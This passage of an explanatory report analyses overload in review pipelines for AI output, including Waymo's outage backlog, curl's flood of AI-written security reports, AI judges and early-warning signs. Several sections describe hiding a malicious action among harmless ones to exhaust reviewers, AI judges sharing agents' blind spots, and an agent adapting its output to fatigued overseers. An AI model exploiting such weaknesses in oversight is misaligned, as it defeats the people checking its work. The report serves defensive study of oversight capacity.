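Most of the reduction in cost came from responding to the queue. Also accounting for drift lowered the cost by only another 3.5%, but it cut severe errors by 45%. The fixed threshold is a weak baseline. It kept an average of only 0.22 tasks with reviewers, so by Little's law it escalated at most about 3% of tasks and left the reviewers almost idle. The paper also gives the reviewers' total capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five reviewers at 1.2 tasks a minute each would handle only six, and it is unclear which figure the results use.

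Suppose a manager escalates every task whose expected error cost is 4 or more. With the simulation's costs and risk scores, reviewers then receive about 4.6 tasks a minute when the system is stable and 6.6 when it drifts, but they can handle only six. A five-minute drift adds only about three tasks to the queue. But Wang and Rachev write that replacing a faulty model takes hours to weeks. After one day of drift, about 800 tasks would be waiting, which is more than two hours of work for the whole team.

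Wang and Rachev also derive a limit that applies to every policy. For each state, they calculate how many tasks people must review to keep errors within a set tolerance, then average these numbers over time. If the average exceeds the reviewers' capacity, the company must accept either a queue that keeps growing or more errors than it allows. If the average is below capacity, some policy can keep errors within the tolerance and the average queue finite. Under the manager's rule in this example, the average is about five tasks a minute. That is below capacity, even though every drift overloads the pipeline, because the system drifts only a fifth of the time. However, even when the average queue is finite, tasks can still miss a 15-minute deadline for hours at a time.

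This model assumes that the drift ends by itself and that reviewers never tire or make mistakes. Wang and Rachev list both simplifications as future work. If engineers need reviewers' verdicts to retrain the AI model, a backlog caused by drift could delay the retraining and so prolong the drift.

### When escalations arrive together

Erlang C assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant average rate. Drift breaks this assumption because one cause produces many escalations. Suppose the five operators receive 21 cases an hour for 16 hours and then 36 an hour during four hours of drift. The average is still 24 an hour, for which Erlang C predicts that 12% of cases wait more than 15 minutes.

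The queue now grows by six cases an hour during the drift and takes more than two hours to clear afterwards. Even without random variation, about 29% of cases wait more than 15 minutes, and the longest wait is 48 minutes. If the drift instead lasts one full day in every five, the average load is the same, but the share of late cases rises to about 39% and the longest wait to almost five hours. Erlang C would be roughly right only if surges were too short to build a backlog.

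A surge of this kind hit Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

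According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, and just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. If each of the 7,000 crossings had led to one request, each assistant would have received a seemingly manageable average of about nine an hour. A company director told city supervisors that the cars coped well early on and that the trouble came in the evening, which a daily average would not show. Waymo has not published the number of requests, and it declined to tell the supervisors how many cars each assistant covers.

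When the cars failed closed, they stopped, which was not a safe default at an intersection. Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that cars blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. City staff also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

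Waymo ended the surge by pausing its service and sending the cars back to their depots in waves, which is load shedding. The power was still out at the time, so nobody can tell whether the backlog would have outlasted the outage. The incident is therefore evidence of correlated escalations but not of metastable failure. Stalled cars added to the congestion, but Waymo does not say whether this led to more requests.

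The company has since begun giving its cars information about power outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This reduces requests when they would otherwise surge, as the rising threshold does in Wang and Rachev's policy. But people also check fewer crossings on the days when the streets are least normal, so the safety of the change depends on how well the cars judge those intersections alone.

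## The curl project's security inbox and the flood of AI-written reports

Waymo could take the cars that were sending it requests off the road because it owned them, but the maintainers of curl have no such control over the people who send them security reports. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Anyone may report a suspected vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Almost all reporters now use AI to find flaws or write them up, so the small team that assesses the reports is in effect checking AI output.

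### How many reports, and how many were real

Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, publishes figures on the inbox. The figures in the table come from the posts *curl bug-bounty stats*, *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *The pressure*, and from weekly emails of 20 and 27 December 2025 and 8 August 2026. The bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, began in April 2019.

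| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| First 477 reports under the bounty | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| Week to 20 December 2025 | 12 | None |
| Week to 27 December 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| Spring 2026, after the bounty ended | About double the 2025 rate | 15% to 16% |
| May 2026 | More than 1 a day | No figure |
| July 2026 | Inbox closed | – |
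| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 1 |

In mid-2025 the security team had seven members. According to Stenberg, each report occupied three or four of them for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. With 5% of reports valid, the team would have spent 30 to 240 person-hours assessing reports for every real vulnerability. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could use up all their time for the week.

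A false report takes longer to reject when it is well written. In December 2023, Stenberg read the relevant code three times in 19 minutes before asking a reporter where the supposed flaw was. He closed the case that afternoon, after the reporter gave a series of invented answers. Two years later, one report was 736 lines long.

The project tried several ways of discouraging bad reports. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. LWN, a free software news site, reported from a talk by Stenberg that this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming had some effect, but not enough.

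### After the rewards ended

curl stopped paying rewards on 31 January 2026, by which time the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. The project also moved its inbox from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. Stenberg's weekly email of 12 February 2026 said that reports had become less frequent but that it was too early to draw conclusions. The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and the number of reports soon rose above its 2025 level.

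Removing the incentive therefore reduced the load for a few weeks at most, and the change of platform may explain part of that reduction. Rewards had never fully explained the flood either, since in HackerOne's data, report numbers were flat or slightly falling at other open-source projects that paid them, including Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's rose sharply.

Report quality did recover. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied under the name bagder that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better AI models are plausibly the main cause, since maintainers of more than twenty other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Ending the rewards may also have driven away people who submitted invented flaws for money, but the two changes came too close together to separate their effects.

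Better reports created more work. The team can close a false report after disproving it, but for a real vulnerability it must write a fix, find out when the flaw first appeared and publish an advisory. Doubling the number of reports and tripling the share confirmed means about six times as many vulnerabilities to handle. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026, the project received 18 reports within 24 hours on one Thursday that month, a number that had taken two months to arrive two years earlier. By late November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

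One of them was among the worst in curl for years. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's AI-based OSS Scanner. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Tong reported it on 15 September. Despite a heavily loaded inbox, the team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

### Overloaded, but probably not metastable

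From March to June, new reports kept arriving at a high rate, which is an ordinary reason for the team to be overloaded. A metastable failure would have continued after that rate fell. The best evidence on whether the overload would have continued comes from July, when curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. Customers with paid support contracts kept their normal service.

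At one report a day, the closure would have held back about 33 reports. If reporters had behaved like the clients in a retry storm, most of those would have arrived on reopening, as Stenberg had feared. The first report came after 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, and in an email of 14 August 2026 Stenberg still described the frequency as "rather low". Other security teams to which Stenberg belonged saw little slowdown in July.

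The maintainers also recovered quickly. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg wrote that they felt relieved within days and went back to neglected work. A loop may still have existed before July, since shutting off the load for a month would also have ended many metastable failures. But the low number of reports in August shows that a backlog did not build up during the shutdown and arrive afterward.

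Stenberg's posts describe several things that could have formed a loop:

- **Duplicates.** AI tools lead different people to the same flaw, and they can keep reporting it until a fix is public. A slower team would then receive more duplicates, much as a slow server receives more retries. Stenberg mentions duplicates often but does not count them.
- **Disputes.** One reporter appealed to MITRE, which helps run the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, after curl declined to list a bug it had already fixed. MITRE asked the team for its reasons in February, May and June 2026, and then agreed with curl. This was the first such dispute since curl had gained the right to assign its own catalogue numbers, so disputes added little work overall.
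- **Lost reviewers.** Stenberg wrote in May that he might have to reduce his hours, and in October that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. Losing a reviewer would have left more work for the others, but the posts mention nobody leaving.
- **Searches prompted by fixes.** When curl announces fixes, many researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repairs, according to Stenberg.

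The last of these is real feedback, but a rough calculation suggests that it cannot easily sustain an overload. If 15% of reports lead to a fix and each fix prompts two new reports, the total number of reports rises by about 43%. Each fix would have to prompt almost seven new reports for the loop to sustain itself. An overloaded team also announces fewer fixes, which weakens the loop unless the team rushes its fixes and leaves gaps for others to find.

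By October the project was again describing an "avalanche" of reports. The posts don't include weekly queue lengths or review times, so a weak feedback loop is still possible. But the overload did not persist when the load fell in February and August, and the pressure returned with new reports. curl is therefore a case of repeated ordinary overload, with no evidence so far of metastable failure.

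### Whether AI assistance would clear the queue

If AI can write reports faster than people can assess them, it may also be able to help assess them. curl already uses AI tools to review proposed code changes and to search for flaws before outsiders report them. These searches may reduce later reports, but they also create immediate work. In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining finding was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it reported.

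A reviewer who had accepted that patch would have saved time that day and created a much larger job later. This is the situation that Bartolucci and Vivo model in *Queue & AI*. If a person checks each AI draft for r hours and escaped errors return as rework, the average human time per task is:

average time with AI = r + p(r) × average rework time

Here p(r) is the chance that an error escapes after r hours of checking. More checking lowers it, but each extra hour helps less, and some errors may escape however long the check. Utilisation must stay below 100%, so the team can keep up only if:

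arrivals per week × average human time per task < hours of human attention available per week

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to assess reports. Assessing a report by hand takes six hours on average, with a standard deviation of three. With AI assistance, every report takes two hours to check, and some also need a fixed amount of rework. These figures are invented, but six hours is within the range Stenberg gave for 2025.

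| Method | Average human time per report | Average wait at 5 reports a week | Average wait at 8 reports a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6 hours | 11 working hours | Grows without limit |
| With AI, 10% need 20 hours of rework | 4 hours | 6.5 working hours | 26 working hours |
| With AI, 5% need 60 hours of rework | 5 hours | 33 working hours | Grows without limit |
| With AI, 20% need 20 hours of rework | 6 hours | 25 working hours | Grows without limit |

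At eight reports a week, the team needs 48 hours to assess them by hand but has only 40. The AI system in the second row reduces this to 32 hours, which the team can manage. To keep up, the team must use it for more than half of the reports, because the average time per report has to fall below five hours. The system in the last row saves no time overall, because it cuts the first assessment from six hours to two but adds four hours of rework.

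At five reports a week, the system in the third row produces the variance wedge: it shortens the average task by an hour but triples the wait. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI assistance shortens the average wait only if:

(1 + c²) with AI / (1 + c²) by hand < (time by hand / time with AI)² × (spare share with AI / spare share by hand)

As before, c² measures how much handling times vary. The spare share is the fraction of the team's time that is unused. The right-hand side is the extra variability possible before waits rise. In the third row, the left-hand side is 6.3 and the right-hand side is about 2.2, so waits rise. In the second row, they are 2.6 and 4.5, so waits fall. The limit is highest when the team is almost overloaded working by hand, because even a small time saving then increases spare capacity by a large proportion.

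An overloaded team therefore has the most to gain from AI assistance, provided that checking and rework together take less time than manual work. Nobody has published these times for curl, but Stenberg reports that AI-written reports often include good reproducers, which are programs that trigger the flaw. A maintainer can run one instead of relying on the report's explanation, which shortens checking without letting more errors through. Similarly, curl's maintainers need not look at a code contribution until it has passed about 200 automated test jobs.

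### More reviewers or fewer submissions

Even effective assistance may only buy time if anyone can submit and AI keeps making submissions cheaper. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, multiplies the number of submissions by the review time each needs to get the total load. If the load grows at a compound rate g while hiring adds a constant amount of capacity each year, the load overtakes capacity after t years, where:

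(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t)

The initial slack, s, is capacity divided by load, and a is the yearly increase in capacity as a share of its starting level. If a team starts with twice the capacity it needs and its load grows by 30% a year, it becomes overloaded after 2.6 years if it hires nobody. If it adds 10% of its original capacity every year, it lasts about 3.9 years. For a team that hires nobody else, doubling capacity always adds the same amount of time, ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is 2.6 years at this growth rate. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time before overload.

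In May 2026 curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, so the number had roughly doubled each year. At that rate, if the team doubled in size, the number of reports per person would return to its previous level after about a year.

The argument depends on growth continuing. curl's reports fell in February and August, and Stenberg relays a suggestion that discoveries may level off within a few years, as they did with earlier automated testing. Naito also proves that the load never overtakes capacity if capacity grows at the same compound rate or faster. The main dispute is whether AI could make capacity grow that fast. Naito treats AI assistance as a limited improvement in reviewers' speed, but repeated improvements could compound if they kept reducing the time people spend on both checking and rework.

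Naito proposes limiting the load that enters review without judging the content of submissions, because judging it with AI would bring back the risk of error and judging it by hand would use the capacity the limit is meant to protect. The system would score each submission on features a computer can count, such as pages and references, and admit only as much scored load as reviewers can handle. Submitters could exceed the cap by accepting a waiting period tied to their identity. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, this system postponed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. Most of that advantage disappeared if the limit's effect faded within about six years, for example because people learned to get around it.

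Some of the burden would fall on honest submitters. If curl received one report a day, 15% of them valid, and admitted half without regard to content, it would delay about one report of a real vulnerability every two weeks. A score based on length would discourage 736-line reports, but it could also penalise a careful reporter who attached a long reproducer. Naito lists privacy, unequal burdens and timely access among the ethical concerns, and accepts that wealthy submitters could pay their way past the friction. The proposal is meant for fields such as patent examination, where no mechanical check can settle whether a submission is correct. Curl is partly an exception because reproducers allow some reports to be checked mechanically.

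A submission fee would limit the number of reports more simply. Stenberg considered charging one and refunding it to honest reporters, but called the idea "rather hostile" for an open project. In January 2026 he rejected fees for the time being, because international payments and refunds would create work and some people with real findings would be unable or unwilling to pay.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. It has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg expects each report to need as much work as before, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit flaws that users have not yet patched.

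## What the cases share, where they differ, and what warns of collapse

curl's maintainers recovered once fewer reports arrived, whereas Amazon's lease manager stayed stuck after its database had come back. A metastable failure needs feedback strong enough to produce the second outcome. Set side by side, the eight cases show how rarely anyone has observed such feedback, and how differently an overload can look to the people in charge.

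| Case | Trigger | Sustaining loop | What operators could see | What ended the failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated server | Ten-minute surge | Timeouts cause retries | A full queue and a busy server | Nothing, in the 30 minutes simulated | Model |
| Amazon's server leases, 2025 | Loss of a database | Renewals expire and rejoin the queue | Errors that suggested a lack of capacity | Throttling and restarts | Incident |
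| OpenAI's outage, 2024 | A new monitoring service | None confirmed | Services that looked healthy while cached addresses lasted | Removal of the service | Incident |
| Call centres and hospitals | Burst of arrivals | Slower staff, sicker patients or rework | Long queues | Chance, in simulations | Measured responses, modelled persistence |
| Approval gate | Too many requests | Trust, habit or training may keep scrutiny low | A short queue and a high approval rate | No lasting failure observed | Measured loss of scrutiny, inferred loop |
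| Automated monitors | Doubled traffic | Missing labels make the next monitor worse | Labels that look consistent | An older version of the monitor, in an invented example | Measured error rates, inferred loop |
| Escalation path | Model drift or a power cut | Timed-out tasks start again | An average wait within the deadline | Waymo paused its cars while the power was still out | Model, and an incident with no confirmed loop |
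| curl's inbox | Cheap AI-written reports | None strong enough | More reports each week | Fewer reports | Incident |

Only the simulated server and Amazon's leases have both a known feedback loop and an overload that clearly outlasted its trigger, and neither involves human reviewers. The loops proposed for the other cases resemble these two in that work finished too late or too hastily creates more work.

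The cases differ most in whether the length of the queue shows the problem. A retry storm fills the queue, so anyone who looks at it can see the overload, if not the cause. At an approval gate, the queue can stay short while reviewers stop reading the requests, and a monitor trained on bad labels can even shorten the queue.

### From a busy team to a lasting failure

The argument that AI oversight can fail in this way has four premises:

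1. Review teams carry enough load for a shock to overload them.
2. Such shocks occur.
3. Overload creates more review work or reduces the team's ability to do it.
4. This effect is strong enough to continue after the shock.

All four must hold for the same pipeline at the same time.

A team can be at risk well below full capacity. If agents resubmit each late request once and reviewers slow down by 20% under pressure, the stable threshold is 1 / (2 × 1.25), or 40% of normal capacity. Whether real teams work above such a level is mostly unknown. OpenAI's seven alerts a day suggest a light load, while curl's maintainers had too much work for months. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agents that act faster than people can review as a risk factor, but adds that a deployment can have several risk factors and still work well.

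The evidence for shocks is much stronger, and includes Waymo's power cut and the 18 reports that reached curl within 24 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also points out that agents built on the same base model share its blind spots, so many of them can go wrong at once.

An attacker can also create a shock on purpose. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who hides a malicious action in a stream of harmless ones, so that a tired reviewer will approve it. With a guard that sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, the attack has a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. With one that sends only 26%, the reviewer stays fully alert for about the first 100 harmless actions. After 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time with either guard.

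Researchers have measured some of the effects of overload on staff, including slower service in call centres and less careful approvals among Anthropic's testers. They can control an AI reviewer's effort exactly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment with drafts that contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The AI reviewer caught a third of the errors when it could look up only one figure, and all of them when it could look up nine, enough to check every line. However, lower scrutiny lengthens the queue only if the missed faults come back to the same team. It is easier to establish whether agents resubmit work, because a company can look up the rule in its own software.

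Persistence is the weakest premise because none of the AI oversight cases shows it, although engineers have recorded it in software and operations researchers have derived it for staffed queues. The argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that a pipeline can fail this way if agents resubmit late requests, approvals expire, tasks restart from the beginning, or a monitor retrains on whatever labels a busy team produces. It doesn't establish how many pipelines have these features.

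### Three objections

OpenAI's main outage, Waymo's backlog and curl's inbox can fairly be called ordinary overloads, but the difference between overload and metastable failure can be defined exactly. In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh and colleagues compare two copies of a system, one that starts empty and one that starts in the suspected bad state, and give both the same input. If some continuing input keeps their outputs different forever, the state is weakly metastable. If such an input still exists no matter what finite input comes first, the state is strongly metastable. In their retry example, a queue of four is weakly metastable because three quiet rounds clear it, while the queue of ten never empties and is strongly metastable.

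A manager cannot run two copies of a team, but can compare its recovery with what ordinary overload predicts:

expected clearing time = backlog / (normal capacity − new cases per hour)

A reviewer who decides ten cases an hour, receives eight and has 60 waiting should catch up in 30 hours of work. If 50 are still waiting by then, and new cases have arrived no faster than usual, something is adding work or slowing the reviewer.

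A company can add AI reviewers whenever it needs more review capacity, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that AI judges may make the same errors as the agents they check. They can also leave people with a lot of work. *EverydayBench* (2026) tested AI judges on 472 planted errors, such as swapped citations and changed figures. The best set-up caught 90.7% of the errors and flagged 11.7% of the unmodified controls. At those rates, 1,000 cases of which ten are faulty would produce about 125 flags. People would have an eighth of the original work, but their workload would return to its original level once the company ran eight times as many agents.

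Adding more copies of a judge does not remove a bias that the copies share. Three judges that each miss 20% of faults independently will all miss the same fault less than 1% of the time, but if they have the same blind spot, that rises to 20%. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automatic evaluators with human labels on 2,160 test episodes and found that the judges' errors leaned in consistent directions. The judges passed between nine and 11 of the 11 cases in which people had confirmed that an agent committed too early.

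The remaining objection is that a loop ends when late cases simply drop out of the queue. This is often true. Suppose that each dropped case leads to r new ones. If r is 1 or less and the normal load is below capacity, the total load falls until the overload is over. If r is greater than 1, there is a tipping point:

tipping load = capacity + (capacity − normal load) / (r − 1)

The earlier team of five operators can decide 30 cases an hour and normally receives 18. Each task needs five approvals and restarts from the beginning after a timeout. If a timeout is equally likely at every step, a restart repeats three requests on average, so r is 3. The tipping load is then 36 requests an hour, which is consistent with the rough calculation for that team.

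A company can bring r close to zero by failing open, but that ends the check as well as the loop.

### Signs that point to a particular loop

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* includes measures of reviewer load, such as time spent per case and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch. These measures are good at revealing when reviewers are checking cases less carefully. The framework also suggests a maximum load per reviewer, risk level and time period. To detect feedback loops that involve resubmissions and deadlines, a team also needs to count repeat and late cases.

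| Warning sign | Loop it can detect | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest case gets older | Requests that expire and rejoin the queue, or cases that grow while they wait | A resubmitted case looks new unless the system keeps its original date |
| More repeat submissions | Retries, restarts and rework | Agents may reword requests, and repeats begin only after the timeout |
| Longer reviews | Tired reviewers or growing cases | The mix of cases may have become harder |
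| Shorter reviews | Hurried decisions that return as rework | Better tools also save time |
| A higher approval rate, or fewer overrides | Growing trust in the agent, which leads to less checking | The agent may really have improved |
| Fewer planted faults caught | Any loss of scrutiny, even with an empty queue | Reviewers may learn to recognise the plants |
| More late cases | Timeouts that restart tasks | An acceptable average wait can hide them |
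| Slower recovery from a small surge | Feedback that strengthens as the queue grows | Feedback that starts only at a threshold leaves no trace |

The table omits approvals per hour because they can rise whether or not trouble follows. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per step and normally receives 30. A surge that did no lasting harm briefly raised goodput because the server had more requests to handle. A review team with time to spare will also approve more cases an hour at the start of a surge.

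Combinations of signs are more informative than single signs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also propose recording whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. To detect the loop that runs through an agent's training, they would compare the agent's style with signs of fatigue in its reviewers. If its summaries become more confident and easier to skim as reviewers tire, the agent may be adapting to weak oversight.

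Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to improve it. If a company set a minimum time per review, reviewers could meet it by leaving cases open while doing something else.

### Planted faults as a measure of reviewers

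Planted faults measure scrutiny more directly than any other sign in the table, because the tester knows the right answer. But it is hard to make them representative of real faults. One judge in the *EverydayBench* tests caught 99% of citations swapped for ones from another domain but only 68% of changed figures. A company that planted only swapped citations would think the judge caught almost every fault.

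*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gave 20 people AI-written work with eight planted defects. Five were visible in the text, and three could be found only by checking a claim against its evidence. Using both kinds of defect at a review gate would help show what kind of scrutiny is missing. Catching fewer of the visible defects would suggest that reviewers were skimming, while a drop only in the defects that required checking would suggest that they still read the cases but no longer verified the claims.

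Chance matters when few faults are planted. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 90% of planted faults, and the manager plants 20 a week and investigates whenever the reviewer catches fewer than 16. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of weeks. If the reviewer's true catch rate fell to 70%, the rule would trigger one in 76% of weeks. An overload can develop in hours, so weekly results may come too late, but pooling results from ten reviewers would give 20 observations every half-day. At six minutes per planted fault, the checks would take two hours of each reviewer's week. The system must also stop a planted fault from taking effect if a reviewer approves it.

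*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends replaying past cases to separate the effect of load from lack of skill. Reviewers with enough time and resources establish the right answers, and the company compares these with what people catch under the normal load. The difference shows which faults people miss because they are too busy.

### A steady queue that hides a problem

An invented example shows why a team needs to track these signs as well as the length of its queue. A reviewer starts to hurry during a busy week and keeps hurrying after the number of new cases returns to normal. The calculation uses the classical single-reviewer model and assumes the results for planted faults.

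| Measure | Ordinary week | Two weeks after the surge |
|---|---|---|
| New cases per hour | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Returned cases per hour | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Share of cases that are repeats | 5% | 24% |
| Average review time | 6 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Utilisation | 80% | 80% |
| Average number of cases in the system | 4 | 4 |
| Average time from arrival to decision | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Planted faults caught, out of 20 | 18 | 12 |

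The average queue has not changed, because the time saved on each review exactly offsets the extra cases that come back. Decisions also come sooner, so a manager who watched only those two figures would be pleased. But the share of repeats has almost quintupled, and a reviewer who still caught 90% of faults would catch 12 or fewer out of 20 in less than one week in a thousand.

The reviewer also cannot easily return to the normal pace of six minutes a case. Capacity would drop to ten cases an hour, exactly the number now arriving, so the queue would grow until the cases returned because of earlier mistakes ran out. A manager who judged the change by the length of the queue would probably tell the reviewer to speed up again.

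### Critical slowing down

Slower recovery from a small surge is the only sign in the table with a general theory behind it. Critical slowing down is the tendency of a system near a tipping point to take longer to recover from small disturbances. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain it with a system that receives a random shock at regular intervals. If y is its distance from the normal state, then:

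next y = a × y + shock, where a = e^(−k × Δt)

variance of y = variance of the shocks / (1 − a²)

Here k is the rate of recovery and Δt is the time between shocks. a is also the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one value and the next. As the system nears the tipping point, k falls toward zero, so a approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in daily data, a disturbance takes 6.6 days to halve instead of one, and typical fluctuations double.

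Alvaro and colleagues also connect slow recovery with eigenvalues near zero, but their result is about how long a server takes to move between its healthy and overloaded states. Critical slowing down might give a warning because it affects how quickly a system that is still healthy returns to normal.

Slow recovery from small surges can warn of collapse when feedback acts gradually. In the ten-agent call centre, every waiting caller slows the staff a little, and ten waiting callers are the tipping point. Ignoring chance variation, a surge of eight callers takes about 90 minutes to shrink to one, compared with 30 minutes if the staff kept their normal speed. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues suggest measuring recovery with deliberate disturbances that are too small to cause collapse. A manager could do this by holding back a few routine cases and releasing them together.

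A loop with a timeout would pass that test. The reviewer who decides ten cases an hour receives eight, from agents that resubmit after four hours. A surge of 20 cases clears in ten hours, just as it would if the agents never resubmitted. The loop starts only when about 40 cases are waiting. *Anticipating critical transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) warns that repeated recovery from small disturbances can give a false impression of resilience. Caribbean coral reefs recovered from one tropical storm after another until the 1980s, when a disease outbreak among sea urchins led to a large-scale collapse.

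The same review notes that a sudden large shock may come without any slowing beforehand. An overnight failure that sends a team ten times its usual cases would be such a shock. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that even when a system approaches its tipping point gradually, the warning signs may appear only very close to that point if the system has several interacting variables.

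False alarms are just as much of a problem, and a plain review queue produces them. It has no second stable state, but it still slows down near full capacity. Queueing theory gives the time scale on which it forgets a disturbance:

relaxation time = 1 / (√μ − √λ)²

For a reviewer who can decide ten cases an hour, this is 1.2 hours when five cases arrive an hour and 38 hours when nine do. The slowing warns that the reviewer has little time to spare, but not that the queue could get stuck. Kefi et al. (2013) similarly concluded that slowing down in ecosystems can signal a possible loss of stability in general, but that indicators specific to catastrophic shifts are still lacking. Comparing a team's recovery time with the expected clearing time avoids part of this problem, because the expected time already allows for a high normal load.

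Hindsight can make warning signs look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, simulated thousands of records and kept only those in which the system had strayed unusually far from its normal state by chance. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions, even in a model with only one stable state. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) had shown the same bias in records chosen because a system had collapsed. A company that examines only the weeks before its outages can make this mistake, so it should also check how often the same pattern appeared without an outage following.

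Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, found 229 papers that had applied early warning signals to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success and 3.4% reported clear failure. Dakos and colleagues advise caution because most of the studies examined tipping points that were already known, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

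*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports a less encouraging field test, which used temperature records from honeybee colonies. The expected trends appeared, but they barely separated the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. In simulations, all the indicators reached statistical significance when the records covered 10,000 days, or more than 27 years. No review team will have a record that long, because its staff, its agents and their models all change much faster.

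A fall in the hives' average temperature predicted collapse slightly better than the slowing-down signs, though still not well. If review queues behave similarly, a manager will learn more from counting repeats and the planted test items that reviewers miss than from statistics on how the queue fluctuates.

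## How much spare capacity and which limits keep a pipeline recoverable

A manager can turn the stable threshold into a staffing figure by estimating the team's capacity, the number of times a late case can come back, and how far overload slows the reviewers. Suppose ten reviewers can decide 100 cases an hour between them and receive 70. Agents resubmit an unanswered case up to twice, so one case can become three. Fatigue can cut the team's capacity by a quarter, which is a degradation of 1.33. The threshold is then:

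100 / (3 × 1.33) = 25 cases an hour

At 70 cases an hour, the team is in the vulnerable state even though 30% of its capacity is free. The table shows how the threshold depends on the rule for late cases, and how many reviewers the team would need to raise the threshold above 70 cases an hour.

| Rule for unanswered cases | Largest work amplification | Stable threshold, in cases an hour | Reviewers needed |
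|---|---|---|---|
| Agents resubmit twice | 3 | 25 | 29 |
| Agents resubmit once | 2 | 37.5 | 19 |
| Resubmissions stay below 10% of requests | 1.1 | 68 | 11 |
| Software merges duplicates | 1 | 75 | 10 |

Merging duplicates protects this team as well as hiring 19 more reviewers would. The 10% rule comes from *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services. Google calculates that allowing three attempts per request can almost triple the load, and that the 10% limit keeps it to about 1.1 times the original.

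Resubmissions multiply when several layers of software retry. If an agent submits each case up to three times, and the program that runs the agent attempts each task up to three times, one case can be submitted nine times. The threshold then falls to about eight cases an hour. Google therefore allows retries only from the layer directly above the overloaded one.

These inputs are invented, and researchers have measured few of them for AI oversight. A team could measure its own:

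- **Capacity** is the number of decisions an hour when cases are always waiting, provided reviewers still catch an acceptable share of planted faults. Google warns that counting requests is a poor measure because some need far more work than others. If the average review grew from six minutes to eight, this team's capacity would fall from 100 cases an hour to 75 without anyone tiring.
- **Amplification** has a ceiling set by the resubmission rule. To find the actual figure, software can attach an attempt number to each request, as Google's clients do, and the team can divide submissions by distinct cases in its busiest hours.
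- **Degradation** is the reviewers' normal speed divided by their speed after several hours with a long queue. An exercise measures it more safely than a real overload.

The estimate of normal load also needs regular updating. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, says that organisations hope AI coding assistants will raise productivity up to fourfold, and that human code review cannot grow as fast as machine-written code. If review requests grew fourfold, this team would receive 280 an hour.

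### How fast a backlog clears

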